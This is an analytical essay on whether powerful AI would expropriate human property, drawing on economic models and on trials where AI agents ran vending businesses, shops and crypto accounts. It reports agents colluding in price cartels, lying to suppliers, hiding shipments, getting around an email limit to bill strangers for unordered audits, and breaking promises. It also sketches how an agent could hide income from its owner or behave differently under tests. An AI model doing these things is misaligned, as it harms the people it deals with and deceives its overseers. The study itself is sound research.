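A monopolist AI, from which nobody can flee, faces the same calculation for a different reason. If it took everything, people would have no incentive to mine as much zinc again, so a patient monopolist taxes them instead. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He thinks it might even commit itself to a fixed tax rate, as some kings did, to encourage investment. But this gives the AI a reason to protect people's output, not their freedom. Thompson accepts that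 it might enslave people, and that it would then feed, heal and educate them only as far as this was profitable.

In his last case, the AI has no long-term stake because it gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if β, the weight it gives to a later delivery, is at least I/E, where E is the value of the trade and I is what it could gain by ignoring people. If the trade is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 3, β must be at least 0.6. Otherwise, the AI leaves people alone at subsistence.

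Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but in his own model people do better here than under the monopolist if the AI is patient enough, because they get paid in full. That result depends on assuming the AI pays people to work, when an AI strong enough to take whatever it likes could presumably force them to.

### When people make nothing worth taking

All three cases without punishment assume that people produce something the AI wants and could not get as cheaply without them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that mined zinc better than people would leave the mining to them, because its attention is worth more elsewhere, such as in space engineering. But Kulveit's point about copying applies here too, so people are worth employing only if they cost less than another copy of the AI.

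Under full automation, the AI could seize a mine and have machines work it. The table allows for this by changing one number in the example, the yearly gain after the AI has taken everything.

| Plan | First year | Each later year | Total value to the AI (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part each year | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Take everything, mines need people | 10 | 2 | 28 |
| Take everything, machines work the mines | 10 | 8 | 82 |

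The AI now does better by taking everything, however patient it is. It would hold back only if δ were at least 2, which would mean caring at least twice as much about next year as about this one. The same is true whenever s is larger than T, that is, whenever the AI would get more from a mine by holding it than it could collect from human owners.

People could produce much less than their upkeep costs. In the machine-only economy of Korinek's land example, an AI that kept people for their output would lose about seven eighths of what it spent on their upkeep.

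Strikes would no longer work either, because the AI wouldn't need what people withheld. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them through pollution, and that they could pay it to stop. But if the AI has no use for anything they make, they could pay only with their land and other property, which it is strong enough to take.

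His argument applies better to the years before full automation. While an AI still depends on human miners, electricians and chip technicians, it has a selfish reason to leave them enough to keep working. That reason weakens as machines take over more jobs, just as people would come to depend most on their property.

### Would machines fear the precedent?

Some people expect human property to survive anyway, because each machine owner would fear that its own property would be seized next. Suppose 100 machine owners hold 1 unit of wealth each and people hold 5 units between them. If the machines seized the human wealth and shared it equally, each would gain 0.05 units. Each would still lose on average if the seizure also created more than about a 5% chance that stronger machines would later take all its wealth. By this reasoning, a small human share is safer than a large one. If people held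 50 units, each machine would gain 0.5, and only a risk above 33% would deter it.

The argument holds only if there are many owners who can't be sure how strong they will be in the future, and who are cautious or have a lot to gain from investment and trade. Its weak point is that owners fear a precedent only if they think it applies to them. Slaveholders in the American South insisted on their own property rights while the law denied enslaved people almost any, and this didn't make the slaveholders' land less secure. Machines that own property could draw a similar line between themselves and people.

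Young workers could vote to seize the savings of the retired. They don't, partly because they expect to grow old, partly because they care about their parents, and partly because such a seizure would be hard to organise. These reasons may not protect human property from machines, which won't become people and may not care about them. Very capable systems might also find a seizure easy to organise.

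But machines do go out of date. An older AI that newer systems outperform is in much the same position as a person, and it would have good reason to oppose a rule that owners lose their property once they stop being useful. Machine owners' fear of setting that precedent should therefore protect people best if these owners are numerous and keep overtaking each other, and very little if one system dominated or most owners were copies that acted together.

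It also gives some support to Salib and Goldstein. Machines that cannot legally own anything have no property rights that a precedent against human owners could weaken. If they held property through the same registries and courts as people, an attack on human title would weaken their own. That would hold only while they needed the courts, since a machine owner that could defend its data centres by itself would lose little if property law collapsed.

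## What present AI agents do with money and resources

Some AI agents already run shops, bargain with suppliers and spend from bank accounts. The trials are small, but they give the first direct evidence of what agents do when people give them resources. A growing balance alone is weak evidence that an agent is gathering wealth for its own ends, because people may have told it to make money. It also matters whether a person could take the money back.

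### Agents that need energy to keep running

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built 24 simulated worlds in which AI agents had to work to stay active. Each world had six identical agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it ran out. Each day the agents could compete for three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units if answered correctly. They could also send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader, but nobody told them to trade, lend or save.

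The agents produced far less than they used. In the 12 main worlds, they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, while their upkeep came to roughly 3,800. They ran mostly on the energy they started with, and the average agent lasted 11 days. One correct answer a day to the hardest puzzle would have kept all six agents in a world running.

The agents exchanged about 135 units of energy in 86 transfers across 10 of the 12 worlds. In 34 cases the recipient couldn't have covered the next day's charge without the transfer, and in 30 of these it was still active after that charge. The agents also made 18 loans. In half the worlds the elected leader assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the system assigned them at random. Leaders who assigned puzzles gave themselves more of them, and energy became more unequal, but fewer days passed with no puzzles assigned. One agent promised another a puzzle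 in return for its support, won the election, gave all three puzzles to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

Zhang and Shang set up much of this economy before the agents did anything. They supplied the jobs, the rewards, the elections, a way to transfer energy and the penalty for running out. In their standard prompt, they also told agents to survive. The models' training data presumably included many descriptions of loans and campaign promises, so it isn't surprising that they could imitate both. An agent could hold energy, use it or give it away, but it couldn't invest it in building anything that would raise its later output.

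Zhang and Shang tested some of these factors. When they removed the sentence about survival from four worlds, all the agents still ran out of energy, and they helped each other about as often as before. In four other worlds, running out of energy had no effect, and the agents made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Almost all of that drop came from two pairs of worlds running GPT, because the DeepSeek agents made hardly any transfers even when energy mattered. The agents kept competing for puzzles when energy was useless, but this may not show an appetite for resources, because solving puzzles was the only work available.

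The experiment also included one world without puzzles, where the agents made no transfers. This is weak evidence that exchange depends on production, because those agents still had energy left at the end and so had little reason to ask for more. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a similar economy of jobs and donations, but its agents have instructions to maximise energy, so a large store of energy would mainly show that they followed those instructions.

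### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench 2* is a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. An agent gets $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Andon Labs instructs the agent to maximise its bank balance and tells it that nothing else will count.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. The computing for a simulated year cost $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol, so if the simulated dollars were real, both models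 would have earned many times what they cost to run.

The agents reinvested hardly any of this profit in the sense that matters for accumulation. An agent can buy more stock, but it has only one machine to fill and unsold stock is worth nothing at the end, so the profit builds up as cash. CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University, comes closer to real investment. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes how an agent runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and has to spend on advertising, research and capacity well before any money comes back. Most models went bankrupt. A simple program with fixed rules and no AI beat nearly all of them, so a program can accumulate money without having goals of its own.

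Agents' profits in a simulation can also come from money the simulator supplies. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) conserves money among its 100 agents by using a ledger in which every payment from one account goes to another. It notes that two earlier simulated economies lacked this rule. In Vending-Bench, the simulator supplies customers with money to spend, so the results can't show whether agents could support themselves by selling to each other.

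Agents treat their rivals and suppliers much worse when profit is the only goal. In the competitive version of the test, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, organised a price cartel, directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them sweets at a high markup when they ran short. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a less successful cartel, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

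Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it still deceived suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

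This behaviour served the agents' instruction to maximise a balance, so it is better evidence of how far agents will go for an assigned goal than of a goal of their own. Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so deceiving suppliers wasn't necessary for a high score.

### Shops with real money

Agents have done much worse running real shops. Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic began with a vending business at Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic told the Claude agent in its prompt that it owned the machine and should generate profits. The agent legally owned nothing, and people from Andon Labs restocked the machine for an hourly fee. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts.

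Later results were better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles were all introduced together, so nobody can tell which helped. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven such machines, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, but people did the physical work.

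In December 2025, an AI agent running a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal lost the kiosk's $1,000. It had ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and reporters had manipulated it into giving away its stock. Here people took resources from the machine, whereas most accounts of machine accumulation predict the reverse.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how the trials led to shops and cafés within a year. In San Francisco, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop with two human employees. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants, hired painters, applied for a loan and ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000 by spring 2026, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's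 Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and rent takes half of that.

In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's judgment that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. By then, another agent had taken over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a glowing account of the café after two weeks, but a busy opening is poor evidence of profit, especially when the AI manager itself draws customers.

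Luna has more freedom than most shop managers, but its owners can still control almost everything it manages. Andon Labs holds the lease and legally employs the staff. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the pay.

### Starting from nothing

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a harder trial than running a shop, where an agent already has a location and something to sell. Seven leading models each got a computer, an email address, a way to take payments and a bank account with $300. They were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours.

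None of the agents made any money. The total in their seven accounts fell from $2,100 to $1,740, and the computing cost about $2,800 more. The agents attracted 11 genuine visitors and no users. GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged $9,619 in the simulated vending business, offered to repair web pages and got no reply to its first 20 messages. The comparison suggests that a good part of the simulated profit depended on the simulation supplying customers, though three days is a short time to start a business.

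Two of the agents tried to get money from people who hadn't agreed to pay. Qwen 3.8 had been emailing people free reports on their software until it reached its email limits. It then found that a payment company would deliver invoices for it, and billed strangers $12,350 for audits they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 sent advertising to job seekers and issued $81 in similar invoices. Its only income was $5 that it paid to itself. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices after people complained.

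Here too, the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, and they got around the email limit to reach it. Knowing that would not have helped anyone who received one of the invoices. But most of the agents were asleep the majority of the time, which doesn't fit the idea that they strongly wanted money. Meta's Muse model slept for more than 40 hours straight.

Andon Labs ran a similar competition, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with 15 businesses that AI models had thought up. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written digest from December. The businesses made 12 sales altogether, and every business lost money, $2,742 in total. One that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. The five run by an OpenAI model sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89. The digest attributes their small losses to spending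 nothing on advertising.

### Cryptocurrency accounts

A cryptocurrency wallet is the easiest place for an agent to hold money without a legal owner. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, though its maker, Andy Ayrey, kept control of its wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the chatbot $50,000 in bitcoin. Somebody else then created a joke token called GOAT, which the chatbot promoted, and people sent some of the tokens to its wallet. At GOAT's peak, all the tokens in existence were worth about $1 billion, and the chatbot's wallet was worth more than $1 million on paper.

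The token gave its holders no claim on any business or income. Its price depended on people noticing the chatbot and expecting others to buy, so nearly all of the gain came from human attention. Early buyers who sold in time made their profit from later buyers. The wallet grew in value, but the chatbot produced nothing that a machine economy could use.

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for profit. After about two and a half weeks, two were ahead and four had lost money, one of them more than 60%. Luck could easily explain which models won, because the period was short and borrowed money magnified each gain and loss. Nof1 supplied the money and set the goal, so the models were closer to fund managers than to owners.

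### Getting money and computers unaided

To support itself without its owners, an agent would have to obtain money, rent computers and keep copies of itself running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured these skills separately in controlled settings. It found that the models of early 2025 could manage many of the individual steps, such as renting computers from a cloud provider, but had more trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. Models have improved a great deal since, so those weaknesses may not last.

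Success at separate steps can still overstate how well an agent could complete the whole task. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all ten about 35% of the time. An agent that could retry would do better. These tests also measure what a model can do when a researcher asks, so they don't show whether it would try on its own.

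### Signs that a machine was accumulating for itself

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Did it accumulate? | Was that its instruction? | Could a person take the assets back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agent worlds (simulated) | No, upkeep was about four times production | No, but most had an instruction to survive | Yes, the researchers ran the system |
| Vending-Bench 2 (simulated) | Yes, up to 31 times the starting money | Yes | Yes, the money was simulated |
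| Anthropic's office shop | Not at first; it did better later | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco shop | No | It had to run a retail business | Yes, Andon Labs held the lease |
| Seven businesses in 72 hours | No | Yes | Yes, staff stopped runs and cancelled invoices |
| Fifteen new businesses | No | Yes | Very probably, since Andon Labs ran the trial |
| Truth Terminal | Yes, mostly through gifts and a rising token price | Not clearly | Yes, its maker controlled the wallet |

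None of these cases is good evidence that a machine gathered resources for its own ends. Truth Terminal comes closest on the first two questions, but its wallet filled up with gifts from strangers, which tells us more about those people than about the machine.

Researchers could look for such ends by changing the instructions in Vending-Bench so that the agent is told to keep the machine stocked and break even. An agent that still finished the year with $10,000 would have accumulated money without being asked to. It might still have done so out of habit, since developers may have trained the model on business tasks in which profit was the goal.

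It would be more telling if an agent sacrificed part of its assigned goal to keep the money. Suppose the owner collects everything above $1,000 at the end of each month. An agent earns $14,000, reports $9,000 and moves the other $5,000 to an account the owner doesn't know about. If it then spent that money on computing that did nothing for the shop, its assigned goal could hardly explain the whole pattern. Researchers would want to see the same behavior in agents with different jobs, such as bookkeeping or playing chess, because the theoretical argument for gathering resources applies to almost any long-term goal.

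A test in which an agent keeps no money for itself is less reassuring if the model can recognise tests, because it might hand over every dollar in a simulation and behave differently with a real account. Investigators could also look for real accounts that are used year after year to pay for the servers an agent runs on, and from which no person ever withdraws money. Someone hiding income from the tax office could leave similar records, so investigators would also have to find out what the money bought.
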